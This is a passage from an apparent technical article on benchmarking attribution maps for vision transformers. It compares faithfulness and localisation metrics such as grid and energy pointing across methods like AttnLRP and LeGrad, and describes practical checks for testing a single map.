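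The version that Nishankar and colleagues used, called faithfulness correlation, could not distinguish the methods. Averages for every method and model lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no difference between the methods (p = 0.57). Much of this is probably due to the settings. Each of the 20 runs per image removed only 224 pixels, less than half a per cent of the image and about one pixel per patch, which is too small a change to affect the model's output much.

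Twenty runs are also too few for a reliable correlation on a single image. The correlation between two unrelated sets of 20 numbers has a standard deviation of about 1/√19 ≈ 0.23. In the benchmark, the standard deviation between images was 0.22 to 0.25, which is what chance would produce. These results are therefore weak evidence for or against the maps. Removing larger connected regions, with more runs per image, might give a different result.

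There is little earlier independent evidence. Of the six previous comparisons in the benchmark's overview, only one, by Wu and colleagues in 2024, tested vision transformers on real images. They proposed a salience-guided faithfulness coefficient, which scores a map's faithfulness as a single number, but they covered only gradient-based and attention-based methods and did not test localisation or stability.

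### A reversal within one table

Localisation tests avoid the problem of removal because they leave the image alone, but they can disagree just as sharply. In the *DAVE* results, AttnLRP and Transformer Attribution swap places on the same ViT-B model. All figures are percentages, and higher is better:

| Method | Grid pointing, ViT-B | Energy pointing, ViT-B | Grid pointing, DINO-B | Energy pointing, DINO-B |
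|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 58.40 | 60.75 | 37.49 | 75.98 |
| Transformer Attribution | 54.98 | 80.82 | 49.99 | 81.56 |
| LeGrad | 47.71 | 80.06 | 28.96 | 82.26 |

AttnLRP scores 3 points higher than Transformer Attribution in grid pointing but 20 points lower in energy pointing. The ranking also reverses between the two tests on DeiT-III-B, by smaller margins. On DeiT-B and DINO-B, Transformer Attribution scores higher in both tests.

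Grid pointing favours maps that separate classes, because a map that highlights all four pictures of a composite equally scores only 25%. Energy pointing tests one photograph at a time, so a method can do well by finding the most prominent object, whichever class it is supposed to explain. LeGrad comes close to this on DINO-B, where it has the best energy score of the three methods but a grid score of 28.96, barely better than chance.

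Energy pointing also favours smooth maps, because it discards negative scores before adding up the rest. Suppose the object fills half of the image and its pixels alternate between scores of 3 and −1, while the background alternates between 1 and −1. With the negative scores discarded, 75% of the positive attribution lies on the object. Averaging the scores within each patch first gives 1 on the object and cancels the background noise to 0, so the result rises to 100%, even though the averaged map contains less information than the original.

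This probably contributes to the 20-point gap. Transformer Attribution produces one non-negative score per patch, which *DAVE* enlarges by bilinear interpolation, whereas AttnLRP produces signed scores for single pixels. Averaging the AttnLRP maps over patches before scoring them would show how much of the gap remains. However, noise can't explain why AttnLRP does better in grid pointing, since stray positive scores in the other three pictures lower its result there too. On ViT-B, its maps seem to separate the classes better despite the noise.

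AttnLRP's energy score of 60.75 may also be only slightly better than a completely even map would get. In the images used by Nishankar and colleagues, the object's box covered 59% of the picture on average. If the boxes in the other study are about as large, an even map would score about 59.

Large boxes in the middle of the picture make high scores easy to get. A centred square box that covers 59% of a 224×224 image is about 172 pixels wide, so a fixed bright square 112 pixels wide in the middle of every map would lie entirely inside it. That square would score 100% in both the pointing game and energy pointing without any input from the model, but only 25% in the four-picture test.

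Exact outlines reduce this advantage. Grad-CAM on Swin-B scored a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game, but only 51% of its attribution lay within the object's outline. No method with an energy score exceeded 60% on any model. Enlarging a coarse map also helps in the pointing game, because the peak of a broad blob on a large object is likely to fall inside the box even if the blob doesn't follow the object's shape. A localisation score is therefore easier to interpret next to the scores of an even map and a fixed central blob on the same images.

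### Checking a single map

A user can't tell from a published ranking whether a particular map is trustworthy, but four checks that need little compute can expose some of the common failures.

The easiest test is to compute a second map for a class other than the predicted one and compare the raw scores, since rescaling each map separately can hide or exaggerate differences. A clearly different class works best, because similar ones, such as two dog breeds, may share most of their evidence. If the two maps are nearly identical, the method has found something that matters to the model in general, or just a prominent object, but it has not explained the class. If a photograph contains only one object, the user can place it beside a picture of another class and test the combined image.

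Shifting the image shows how much the map depends on the patch borders. The user moves the image by 4 or 8 pixels, computes the map again, moves the new map back and compares it with the original. *DAVE* gives an example in which rotating the image by 5° and shifting it 20 pixels sideways and 8 pixels vertically changed the highlighted features in the AttnLRP and LeGrad maps. With 16-pixel patches, a 16-pixel shift is a useful control because it moves the object but leaves the patch borders in the same place on it. If the map changes after an 8-pixel shift but not after a 16-pixel one, the borders are the likely cause. The user also needs to check the class score, since the map may change because the model's response did.

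A map can pass the shift check and still be wrong. In the wafer experiment, DenseNet121's Grad-CAM maps had a median stability of about 0.99 out of 1 under small shifts, rotations and noise. But they mostly highlighted a lower corner of the wafer whatever the input, and their correlation with the location of the failed chips was only 0.015.

Randomising the weights tests whether the map depends on what the model learned. The user replaces the trained weights with random ones in stages, from the final classifier back to the input, and recomputes the map at each stage. A map that still outlines the object when all the weights are random must get the outline from the image or the architecture. Methods that multiply their scores by the pixel values are particularly prone to this, because the pixel values carry the image's outlines into the map. Rollout has a different problem, because it never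 uses the final classifier. Its map cannot change when only the classifier is random, even though the predicted class may be different.

The last check is to remove the region with the highest scores and measure how far the class score falls. The drop means little by itself, so the user should also remove several other regions of the same size and shape, including some on the object. Repeating the test with two different fills, or by dropping the tokens, shows whether the result depends on how the region is removed. If removing the top region matters no more than removing the others, the map may be wrong, or the model may have used the same evidence elsewhere, such as the cat's second ear. Keeping only the top region helps to distinguish the two. If the model still recognises the class, that region contains sufficient evidence, even though the model does not need it.
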